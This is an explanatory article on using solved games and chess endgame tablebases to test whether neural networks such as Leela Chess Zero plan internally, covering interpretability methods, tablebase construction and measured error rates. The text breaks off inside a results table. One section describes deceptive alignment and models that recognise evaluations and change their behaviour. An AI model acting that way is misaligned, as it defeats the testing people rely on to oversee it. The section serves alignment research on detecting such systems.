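# Using solved games and endgame tablebases to check claims that a neural network plans

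## What does a solved game offer someone checking whether a network plans?

A game is solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. Connect Four and Nim are examples. Chess has not been fully solved, but programmers have computed *endgame tablebases*, which store the exact result of every chess position with at most a given number of pieces. An *oracle* is a table or program that gives the *game value* and the best moves for any position it covers. The game value is a win, draw or loss for the player to move when both sides play perfectly. A move that does not worsen the game value is *value-preserving*, and one position may have several.

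Researchers also use these exact answers to study neural networks. Some networks play games and puzzles very well, and researchers who have examined their internals have concluded that a few of them plan, meaning that they compute something about later moves and use it to choose the present one. An oracle can establish whether the chosen move was right, but it contains no information about how the network arrived at it.

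Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built around a neural network, shows why it is hard to check whether a network plans. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network that proposes moves, without the engine's search code. The network chooses each move in one *forward pass*, a single run of arithmetic from the board position to a move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Suppose a researcher sees it give up a knight for a checkmate two moves later and concludes that it looked ahead. Finding a thousand more good sacrifices would not test that conclusion, because a network that had only learned what winning sacrifices look like would play them too.

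### One move, four ways to find it

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The sequence takes three *plies* (a ply is one move by one player), and no other first move wins. It is the position's *principal variation*, the sequence in which both sides play their best moves. An oracle for this position would return a win for White, a distance to mate of three plies and a single value-preserving move, knight to g6.

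A network could choose that move using a *heuristic*, a rule that maps features of the current position to a move without considering later positions. The rule might give a high score to a knight jump near the enemy king when a rook has a clear path across the board. Training could produce such a rule simply because the pattern is often associated with winning. Nothing in the calculation would represent the pawn's capture or the rook on h4.

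*Look-ahead* means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, possibly along a single line. For example, a pattern of activity in the network might represent the rook arriving on h4 and raise the score of knight to g6. *Internal search* also requires the network to generate several candidate lines, evaluate them and choose between them. It might compare the knight sacrifice, which ends in mate, with an immediate rook move and a quiet pawn move that achieve nothing, then choose the move with the best evaluation. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along one line but did not test whether the network compares lines.

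In *external search*, ordinary code around the network compares the moves. On a board in memory, it plays out the line in which the knight moves to the square, the pawn takes the knight and the rook mates. It does the same for other first moves, then picks the best one. Most strong neural chess engines work this way, using two networks or two outputs of one network to guide the code. A *policy network* ranks the available moves and a *value network* predicts the result of the game. In Monte Carlo tree search, the usual method, the code grows a tree of variations from the current position. It uses the policy ranking to find promising moves and the value prediction to grade each position it reaches. Moves that do well on either count receive more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how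 Leela's policy network learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move, while its value network learns the final result.

A policy network is trained to predict the result of a search. It could do this without learning to search, because training rewards only correct predictions, and a large enough set of heuristics could produce them.

These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who trained small language-model-style networks to solve mazes, treat heuristics and search as partly a continuum in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*. A network might memorise recurring stretches of corridor, for instance, and still have to choose between them at a fork. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raises a different difficulty. Before looking at particular moves, human players often look for threats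 that any good plan must deal with. A network that did the same would have threats as its candidates, and an experimenter looking for candidate moves might find none. Anyone who claims that a network searches should therefore say what it searches over.

### Why anyone wants to detect a mesa-optimizer

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the network's parameters for ones that perform well. If the model it produces is also an optimizer, that model is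 called a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below".

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any procedure to do so. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing. They also observe that a model that stores the right output for every input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. An endgame tablebase is close to a pure example of such a model, since it plays every position it covers perfectly just by looking up the move.

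They thought a network trained to play chess well without external search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. This was a conjecture about a hard game under limited computation, and they contrasted it with tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. The definition also requires more than look-ahead. Evidence that a network represents one future line and acts on it does not establish that it searches among alternatives or ranks them by an objective.

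"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two dangers that make it important to know whether a network plans. A system might become a powerful optimizer without anyone intending it, and take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. Or its objective might differ from the one that training rewarded. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to head for doors or for red things, and during training nobody could tell which it had learned. In mazes with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to head for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture. The paper's greatest concern is deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong objective behaves well in training because doing so serves that objective.

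Ordinary testing is weak against this because the two objectives agree on the cases the test contains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for explaining networks by their internal workings, add that a model may recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour to it. These are reasons to look for the search, and the objective it serves, in the network itself.

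Games and mazes are attractive places to practise checking whether a network plans, because people already know what a good solution and a good search procedure look like there, and so have some idea of what to look for. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports one success, a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and that the paper describes as a working example of a mesa-optimizer.

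### Claims about behaviour, representation and mechanism

"The network planned knight to g6" can mean at least three things. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the network plays the best move. As a claim about representation, it means that the network encodes the coming rook move while it chooses the knight move. As a claim about mechanism, it means that the network finds the knight move by searching. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model does, where the relevant information sits, and how the computation produces the behaviour.

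An oracle can directly check only the claim about behaviour. The experimenter looks up a position and checks whether the network's move preserves the position's value. If the oracle covers the whole game, the experimenter can in principle repeat this for every legal position, and even one move that loses half a point refutes a claim of perfect play.

The oracle helps indirectly with questions about representation. It supplies the correct continuation, in this case that the best move two plies later is rook to h4, but another tool must establish whether the network's activity contains that fact. The oracle's answer is also useful only when the network is following the same line. Jenner and colleagues kept to puzzles that Leela solves because a network that picks the wrong move may be looking ahead along some other line, and nobody knows which line to look for. The same problem arises in positions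 where several moves preserve the value, even when the network plays correctly.

The oracle doesn't show how a network chose its move. Its entry for the position would be the same whether the network used a heuristic, followed one line or compared ten. But an experimenter can use it to build sharper tests, by finding positions with exactly one value-preserving move, or pairs of positions that differ by a single piece but have different game values. Because the positions in such a pair look so similar, a crude rule based on appearance should tend to treat them alike. A more refined rule might distinguish them, so even a perfect score on such pairs wouldn't show which mechanism the network used.

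An experiment can support one of these kinds of claim much more strongly than another. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as a procedure that considers many plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They could change the network's moves by altering its internal activity, and they took this as conclusive evidence that it represents and uses a plan. The same experiments gave them very little evidence of search, because they did not find the network representing several plans at once or anything that scored one plan against another. Their case for search rested on the network's behaviour, chiefly that it solved more levels when given extra computation steps before moving, and they granted that multi-step heuristics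 could explain this.

A wrong move also doesn't refute a claim of planning. A search can be too shallow or misjudge the position at the end of a line, and Sandmann and colleagues report chess puzzles in which the solution is present partway through Leela's network but the network outputs a different move. Game results alone therefore can't refute the claim that a network looked ahead, whether its moves are right or wrong. Testing that claim requires examining the network's internals.

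### Instruments for looking inside

A network works in layers, and each layer turns one set of numbers into the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. The version of Leela that Jenner's team studied has 15 layers, and each of the board's 64 squares has its own list of activations at every layer, so researchers can examine what the network stores in the activations for a single square, such as h4.

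A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations, such as the destination of the best move two plies later. If it succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in some form, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, though the task needs no planning. Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that a powerful probe may infer features the network never uses. NicholasKees and janus note that a probe's failure rules out only the format it could read, so the information may still be present in another.

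*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information it stores. The experimenter runs the network on two similar inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. In the knight puzzle, one could remove a piece so that the sacrifice no longer works, run the network on the altered board, and copy only the activations on h4 into the run on the original board. If the score of knight to g6 drops sharply, the original activations on h4 carried information the network needed to choose that move. If the score doesn't change, that is evidence against the claim that this square carries the look-ahead.

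Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from the altered run into the original shows which are necessary for the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting only one leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a careless experimenter would conclude that neither matters.

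*Ablation* is a blunter method that sets a component of the network to zero to see what depends on it. Zero has no special meaning in the network, so the damage may reflect an unnatural state more than the loss of one particular piece of information. Backup components can also hide the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. It is safer to draw a conclusion when performance survives. Ravichander and colleagues' *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that if a language network still does its task after researchers suppress some information, the network did not need that information, but a drop in accuracy does not establish that the information mattered.

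The *logit lens* passes the activations at an intermediate layer directly to the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. For a chess network, this gives a ranking of moves at every layer, so one can see where knight to g6 first ranks highest. Other moves may rank highest in earlier layers. This does not establish that the network tried and rejected those moves, because a stack of heuristics that corrects its estimate layer by layer would also produce a changing ranking.

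## How are the exact answers computed, and what can be wrong with them?

Every oracle for a two-player game relies on the same condition for perfect play. Count a win for the player to move as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Write v(s) for the value of position s and T(s, a) for the position after move a. The opponent moves next, and one player's win is the other's loss, so move a is optimal when

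−v(T(s, a)) = v(s).

The move must leave the opponent a position worth the negative of what the current one is worth to the mover. In the knight puzzle, White's position is worth +1. Knight to g6 leaves Black a position worth −1, so the equation holds. Any other move leaves Black a position worth 0 or +1, so the equation fails. A move can preserve the mover's value or lower it, but can't raise it, because v(s) already assumes the best move.

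*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) checks small game-playing networks against this equation at every position. The paper also mentions Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that, in a finite game without chance or hidden information, if neither player can force a win, each can force at least a draw. Every position in such a game therefore has a value, whether or not anyone has computed it.

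### Three grades of solution

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when only the value of the starting position is known. Hex is the usual example. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The first player therefore wins on every board size, but the argument doesn't show which moves win, and finding one takes computation. The Computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta finished solving every 9×9 opening in 2012, and showed in 2013 that a centre opening wins on 10×10.

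A game is *weakly solved* when someone also has a strategy that secures this value from the starting position against any replies. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) presents such a strategy for checkers, which is a draw. The strategy never loses, but if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to win, because proving the draw did not require that information.

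A game is *strongly solved* when best play is known from every legal position. Strong solutions matter most for testing a network, because networks make mistakes that soon take their games into positions a weak solution doesn't cover. For example, a weak solution of checkers establishes that the game is a draw, but it may not show whether a network's twelfth move, after an unusual opening, turned a winning position into a draw or a loss.

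*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) proposes a grade between weakly and strongly solved. It covers every position that can arise when one player always makes the oracle's chosen move and the other plays any legal move. Takizawa built such a solution for 6×6 Othello. It suits a program that plays against fallible humans, but it is less suitable for grading a network, because a network that picks a different, equally good move can reach positions the solution doesn't cover.

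### Working backward from the end

*Retrograde analysis* computes exact values by working backward from finished positions. The procedure can be illustrated with a small game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

| Counters left | Value for the player to move | Winning move | Plies to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loss | none | 0 |
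| 1 | win | take 1 | 1 |
| 2 | win | take 2 | 1 |
| 3 | win | take 3 | 1 |
| 4 | loss | none | 2 |
| 5 | win | take 1 | 3 |
| 6 | win | take 2 | 3 |
| 7 | win | take 3 | 3 |
| 8 | loss | none | 4 |

If no counters are left, the opponent has just taken the last one, so the player to move has lost. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. Every move from four leaves one, two or three, which lets the opponent win, so four is a loss. Five, six and seven are wins because the player can reduce each to four. Every move from eight leaves five, six or seven, so eight is also a loss.

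Two rules produced the values. A position is won if at least one move leads to a lost position, and lost if every move leads to a won position. The distances assume that the winner wins as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. A won position's distance is therefore one more than the shortest distance among the lost positions one move away, and a lost position's distance is one more than the longest distance among all positions one move away.

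Positions with four or eight counters are lost whatever the player does, so all three moves satisfy the optimality condition. A network can't make a mistake in these positions, so including them in a test will overstate how well it plays.

### From counters to Connect Four and chess

In Connect Four, players drop discs into the columns of an upright board and try to line up four. Discs never leave the board, so a move from a position with ten discs always leads to one with eleven. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, therefore worked in two passes. The forward pass generated every position that can occur at each ply. The backward pass started from the full boards at ply 42 and labelled the positions at each earlier ply using the labels at the next ply. To save space, the program handled whole sets of positions, encoding each set as a compact yes-or-no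 function of the board's cells. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table.

Chess pieces can move back and forth, so chess has no last ply to start from. A program instead lists every position with a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, and marks each checkmate as lost in zero plies for the side to move. Any position with a move to one of these is won in one ply. A position is lost if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won. The program repeats these two steps until a round marks nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

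A capture or promotion leads to a position in another table, which has to be computed first. A capture leaves fewer pieces, while a promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but replaces a pawn with another piece. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site, gives the resulting order for eight-piece endings: first those without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six.

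Skipping part of this work produces wrong entries. Players nearly always promote a pawn to a queen, but sometimes only promotion to a knight, rook or bishop gives the best result. To compute the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly, a program needs 175 eight-piece endings. If it considers only promotions to a queen, it needs just eight of them, but it will evaluate some positions incorrectly.

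### What a chess tablebase stores

The simplest tables store only win, draw or loss, which is enough to check whether a move preserves the value but not enough to win a game. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* describes how version 0.17.0 of the engine, using such tables, would give up material in a seven-piece position that it was about 99 per cent likely to win, in order to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won. It then had to find the win by itself, and quite often failed. The checkers databases also omit the distance to a win, and at least one ten-piece position in them takes 279 plies to win.

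Most chess tables therefore add a distance. *Distance to mate* is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. Researchers count it in plies, which are single moves by one side, while chess players often count it in full moves, which gives about half the number for the same win. Lichess uses two other measures. *Distance to conversion* counts to the first winning capture, winning promotion or checkmate, and *distance to zeroing* counts to the first winning capture, winning pawn move or checkmate.

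Captures and pawn moves are called "zeroing" moves because they reset the count for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw if neither side has captured or moved a pawn in the last fifty moves. Suppose White can win with a king move that leads to mate in 12 moves, or with a pawn push that leads to mate in 20. The king move is better by distance to mate, the pawn push is better by distance to zeroing, and the two are equal in a win/draw/loss table. If 45 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, and the line starting with the king move contains neither, only the pawn push wins. According to Lichess, distance to zeroing is the only one of these measures that reliably avoids a draw under the rule where that is possible.

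A researcher who counts a network's mistakes has to choose between these standards. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela with exact tables for three- and four-piece endings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. By that standard, a network could move its rook back and forth for fifty moves without making a mistake, and then have to accept a draw. They left open how often this would happen. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used a Connect Four solver that gives faster wins a higher score. A test that accepts only the top-scoring moves counts a slower win as an error, so its error rates are not comparable with those of Haque and colleagues.

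*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) points out that many drawn positions are bad for one player in practice, because a single small mistake loses them the game. An oracle that returns only "draw" doesn't distinguish these positions from comfortable ones.

A chess position's value depends partly on information that isn't visible on the board, such as the count towards fifty moves and castling rights. Castling moves the king and a rook together and is allowed only if neither has moved before, so two boards can look identical but allow different moves. Lichess leaves positions with castling rights out of its new tables. They make up less than 0.2 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, so the omission rarely matters, but a test set should exclude them.

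In Go, rules about earlier positions can change the result of the whole game. Captures remove stones, so a board position can repeat, and rule sets differ in which repetitions they forbid. Most earlier solutions used a simplified rule so that a position's value would not depend on how the players reached it. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved small boards under a common stricter rule that forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simplified rule but only 12 under the stricter one. They also found the move at which the previously published best line fails. Each value is correct under its own rule, so an experimenter has to use the rules under which the network learned to play.

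### Which games have exact answers

The table shows the status of the main games as of late 2026.

| Game | Grade | Perfect play from the start | Positions with stored exact values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7×6 | strong | first player wins | all of them, about 4.5 trillion | Böck |
| Checkers | weak | draw | all with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion | Schaeffer and colleagues |
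| Othello, 8×8 | weak | draw | those needed for the proof | Takizawa, 2023 |
| Chess | unsolved | unknown | all with seven pieces or fewer, and some with eight | Lichess |
| Go, up to 30 points | weak | depends on the board and the rules | those needed for the proofs | Kharma and Schintke |
| Hex, 9×9 and 10×10 | weak | first player wins | those needed for the proofs | Computer Hex research group |

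Connect Four is the best of these for testing a network because it is hard enough to be interesting and the oracle covers every position. The first player's only winning opening move is a disc in the centre column, which wins on ply 41. Of the other six openings, two draw and four lose.

Later papers sometimes overstate the result for checkers. Garrido Merchán calls the game completely solved and says the database of 39 trillion positions covers every legal position. Schaeffer and colleagues count about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, so the database covers fewer than one in ten million. A game starts with 24 pieces, too many for the database, so an experimenter would have to run a new search for most positions in the opening and middlegame.

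In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) selected 2,587 early positions whose values would together prove that the game is a draw. Proving those values required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The resulting program looks up its early moves and calculates later ones with Edax, a strong Othello engine. Some of those calculations are long, and Takizawa says the result only just meets the criteria for a weak solution. The program also isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunders.

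Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of seven-piece chess tables, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set takes up more than 18 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by nearly 100, to about 3.8 × 10¹⁶. The part of the eight-piece set that Lichess announced in February 2026 contains positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. Such positions make up 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. De Man has since written a program that could in principle generate the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted under the name syzygy, he writes that he doesn't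 expect anyone to finish the set before the end of 2030.

### Formulas in place of tables

For some games a short calculation replaces the table. In the counter-taking game, the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of four. Nim has several piles, and on each turn a player takes one or more counters from a single pile. In 1901 Charles Bouton found that the player to move loses exactly when the *Nim sum* of the pile sizes is zero. To compute the Nim sum, you write the pile sizes in binary and combine them with *exclusive or*, which gives a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s.

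Suppose a game of Nim has piles of 3, 4 and 5, which are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Their Nim sum is 010, which is nonzero, so the player to move can win. A winning move makes the sum zero, and the only one here is to take two counters from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5.

*Grundy numbers* extend this rule to every game in which both players have the same moves and a player who can't move loses. The Grundy number of a position is the smallest non-negative whole number that doesn't appear among the Grundy numbers of the positions one move away. A finished position has no moves, so its number is 0. In the counter-taking game, a pile of 1 leads only to 0 and gets 1, a pile of 2 gets 2, and a pile of 3 gets 3. A pile of 4 leads to piles with Grundy numbers 1, 2 and 3, so it gets 0. A position is lost exactly when its Grundy number is 0. The Grundy number of several piles together is the exclusive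 or of their separate numbers, as in Nim. Piles of 5 and 6 have Grundy numbers 1 and 2, which combine to 3, so the position is a win. The two winning moves are taking one counter from the 6 and taking three from the 5.

These formulas let experimenters check piles far larger than any table could hold, but they don't give distances, and many games have no known formula. Kong and colleagues used Grundy numbers for Chomp, in which players remove rectangular bites from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner. Nobody has a simple description of Chomp's best moves, so their oracle computes each grid's Grundy number from those of smaller grids.

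### Puzzles and shortest solutions

Puzzles such as Sokoban have no opponent, so the value of a position is the number of moves still needed to solve it, and a move is optimal if it reduces that number by one. Some positions can't be solved, for instance when a box is stuck in a corner away from its target.

The usual tool is a search method called A*. It keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the number of moves made so far to an estimate of the number still needed, then explores the position with the lowest total next. This estimate is called a heuristic, although it measures distance and doesn't choose moves. It is *admissible* if it is never too high. In Sokoban, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes, is admissible because no solution can use fewer moves.

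If the estimate is admissible, the first solution A* accepts is a shortest one. Suppose A* were about to accept a 20-move solution when an 18-move one existed. Some position on the 18-move route would still be on the list with a total of at most 18, so A* would have explored it first.

*Weighted* A* loses this guarantee. It multiplies the estimate by a factor greater than one, so it usually finishes sooner but may return a solution that is too long. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models with feedback from game solvers, uses weighted A* for Sokoban. Some of its Sokoban distances may therefore be too high, which does little harm in a training signal but would matter in a test of exact play. For Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle, *CAST* works backward from all the solved positions and stores every position's distance to a solution. This is retrograde analysis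 without an opponent, and its distances are exact. Even an exact answer depends on what the solver counts, because the Sokoban solution with the fewest steps may not be the one with the fewest pushes.

### Checking the oracle

An oracle is computed by a program, which may contain bugs. The best protection is for someone else to compute the same thing with different code. Böck's position counts for Connect Four match those John Tromp had published, and the numbers of wins, draws and losses at each ply agree with an earlier partial solution. Garrido Merchán wrote a new retrograde program for two chess endings, compared its position counts with a public computation, and checked its longest distances to mate against the known values, which are 16 moves for king and rook against king and 10 for king and queen against king.

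A wrong position count usually means that the program misidentifies which positions are legal or which are mirror images of each other, but a correct count is no evidence that the values are right. Comparing the longest distance to a win is a better test of the values, because the program calculates that distance from shorter wins. Errors elsewhere in the table could still leave that distance unchanged.

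A more thorough check applies the optimality condition to every entry, comparing each position's value with the values one move away. If the finished positions are labelled correctly and the game can't go on forever, a table that passes is correct. Chess positions can repeat, so a chess table can pass and still be wrong. For example, if two positions lead only to each other, one could be labelled a win for the player to move and the other a loss. The labels are consistent, but neither player can ever give checkmate, so the real result is a draw. Checking distances to mate catches the error, because each position would have to be one ply further from mate than the other, which is impossible.

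Large proofs are harder to repeat. Schaeffer's team checked their results for consistency and had parts of the computation verified independently. They argue that an error 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the overall result. Takizawa, who ran most of the Othello calculation on machines with error-correcting memory, makes a similar argument. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, Delorme (2023), who wrote the Edax engine, reviewed and approved Takizawa's changes to it. The argument about distant errors is reasonable for the value of the starting position, but less reassuring when a network is graded on thousands of individual positions, because each wrong entry produces a wrong grade.

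Nobody could repeat the earlier solutions of empty Go boards because their creators had not released the solvers. Kharma and Schintke published their code, along with the command and outcome of every run used to compute their values. They also compared their solver with a slower one that used no built-in knowledge of Go. Such comparisons matter because solvers save time by skipping moves that look pointless. Filling in one's own *eye*, an empty point that protects a group of stones, is normally such a move. On a board of one row and twelve columns, Black's win under the stricter repetition rule requires Black to fill in an eye, and the solver found the win only after they stopped it from skipping such moves.

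## How close do trained networks come to perfect play?

In a 2021 study that set the pattern for grading chess networks against tablebases, Haque and colleagues tested Leela on about 20.7 million endgame positions. They counted a *mistake* whenever Leela's move changed the game value. They kept only positions where the legal moves lead to at least two different results, so a mistake was always possible.

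The positions came from nine endings, three with three pieces and six with four. In the four-piece endings, each side has a king and one other piece, and either side may be winning. The experiment compared two versions of Leela's network from the same training run. The weak one was taken after only 60 updates from random play, and the strong one was the best the run had produced by May 2021. Each network first chose moves by its policy ranking alone, then with Monte Carlo tree search using at least 400 simulations per move. In each simulation, the search adds a position to its tree and the network evaluates it.

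| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, weak network alone | Mistakes, strong network alone | Strong network, 400 simulations | Strong network, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
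| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

With a pawn on each side, the weak network made a mistake in 10 per cent of positions, the strong network in 0.44 per cent, and the strong network with 400 search simulations in 0.009 per cent. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with it.

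Across the six four-piece endings, the strong network made mistakes in 0.23 per cent of positions without search, while the weak network made them in 0.39 per cent with 1,600 simulations per move. Training therefore improved play more than a large amount of external search did, although some unknown part of the difference is due to the strong network's larger size.

### Rare positions and deep positions

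Haque and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by *decision depth*, which measures how far ahead a player must calculate to be sure of the right move. In a won position, decision depth is the distance to mate. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the longest distance to mate after any of the losing moves. If Black can draw but has three losing moves, which allow mate in 15, 15 and 17 plies, the decision depth is 17.

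Without search, the strong network did not make more mistakes as the decision depth grew. Its error rate was highest at depths that few positions in the ending share, even when those depths were shallow. With 400 simulations, it made mistakes only at greater depths, and how common a depth was no longer mattered. Among these deeper positions, the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

A natural explanation is that the network plays best in the kinds of position it has met most often, while the search corrects errors within its reach. That would fit a network that relies on learned patterns, though error rates alone can't establish how it chooses its moves. The evidence is also incomplete, because Haque and colleagues counted how common each depth is in the tablebase but left for later work how often each one came up in Leela's training games. Results for queen against rook do fit this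 explanation. Only about 3.5 per cent of the positions in that ending are draws, and the strong network without search made mistakes in 2 per cent of the drawn positions it faced, compared with 0.15 per cent of the won ones.

Search sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one. Haque and colleagues traced one case in which White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, and the strong network ranks that move first, just ahead of king to b3, which only draws. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela plays the king move because its value network scores the resulting position slightly higher. At about 2,200 simulations, the tree reaches positions in which both pawns have become queens and White wins Black's queen with a check along the first rank. The value network scores these positions as near-certain wins, and from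 2,700 simulations Leela pushes the pawn.

Haque's master's thesis, a longer report of the same experiments, adds a five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). On a random sample of 830,716 positions, the strong network alone made mistakes in 1.86 per cent of them, about eight times its average for the four-piece endings. With 1,600 simulations the rate was 0.028 per cent, roughly sixty times the four-piece average with the same number of simulations. Because the thesis tested only one five-piece ending, chosen partly for its very long wins, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an extra piece from the difficulty of that ending.

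The longest win in this ending takes 131 plies, and the network chose a winning first move there without search. However, White's king is in check and has four legal moves, two of which win, so a random choice would succeed half the time. A long win can be an easy test if many first moves preserve it. In another position, with a decision depth of only 43, the network chose a winning move without search, but the search ranked drawing moves above winning ones from its 37th simulation to about its 80,000th.

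### Stockfish and KataGo

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish, an engine that combines a small, fast network with a more traditional search. The study used 17 endings with three to five pieces and sampled 1 per cent of the positions in the five-piece ones. To match the engines, the researchers set both to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option allowed but well below its unrestricted strength.

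Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. Both did worst with bishop and knight against a pawn, where Stockfish failed to hold 7.5 per cent of the draws. In four sets of positions where the engines had differed most, searching up to 400 positions eliminated most of both engines' mistakes.

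Leela's error rate also depends heavily on which network it uses. In these results, it made mistakes in about 0.34 per cent of rook-against-rook positions, some thirty times the rate that Haque and colleagues had found two years earlier with their strong network. It failed to preserve 173 wins with king and queen against king, where the earlier network had made no mistakes. A reported error rate therefore means little unless the experimenter names the network and its settings.

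Go is far from solved on a full board, but an exact solver can handle some endgames in which the remaining fights don't affect one another. The solver analyses each fight separately, then works out the best order to play them in. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver to grade KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They began with 22 composed problems in which White wins by half a point with perfect play, usually with only one or two winning first moves. KataGo's strong network found a correct move in 58 per cent of these without search and in 74 per cent with a search of up to 100 positions.

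Husna and Müller then repeatedly doubled the number of search visits, up to 102,400. The strong network's results first improved and then got worse. In one problem with a single winning move, nearly all the later visits went to a losing move.

They also made an easier set of 126 positions by letting the solver play some of the problems out. Many of these have between four and ten winning moves, and the strong network alone was right in 94 per cent of them. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games when it played on from these positions against the solver. Its mistakes often came in long corridors of empty points where several moves have similar values. Among positions where one kind of move was clearly worth the most locally, the strong network alone found a winning move in 93 per cent but a most valuable move in only 82 per cent.

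These chess and Go networks are all several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of current networks.

### Training from scratch on Connect Four and Chomp

In a more recent study, Kong and colleagues trained their own networks on games that an oracle covers in full. They used AlphaZero, the DeepMind method on which Leela is modelled, which trains a program on games against itself. They also tried a variant that kept the same self-play and search but gave the network an extra reward during training for ranking the oracle's best moves highly.

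They trained each version three times and graded 60 complete games of self-play. They counted a move as a match if it was one of the oracle's best moves. In Chomp, they graded only positions that the player to move could win, because every move loses in the other positions.

| Game | Training | Moves that match the oracle | Games with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
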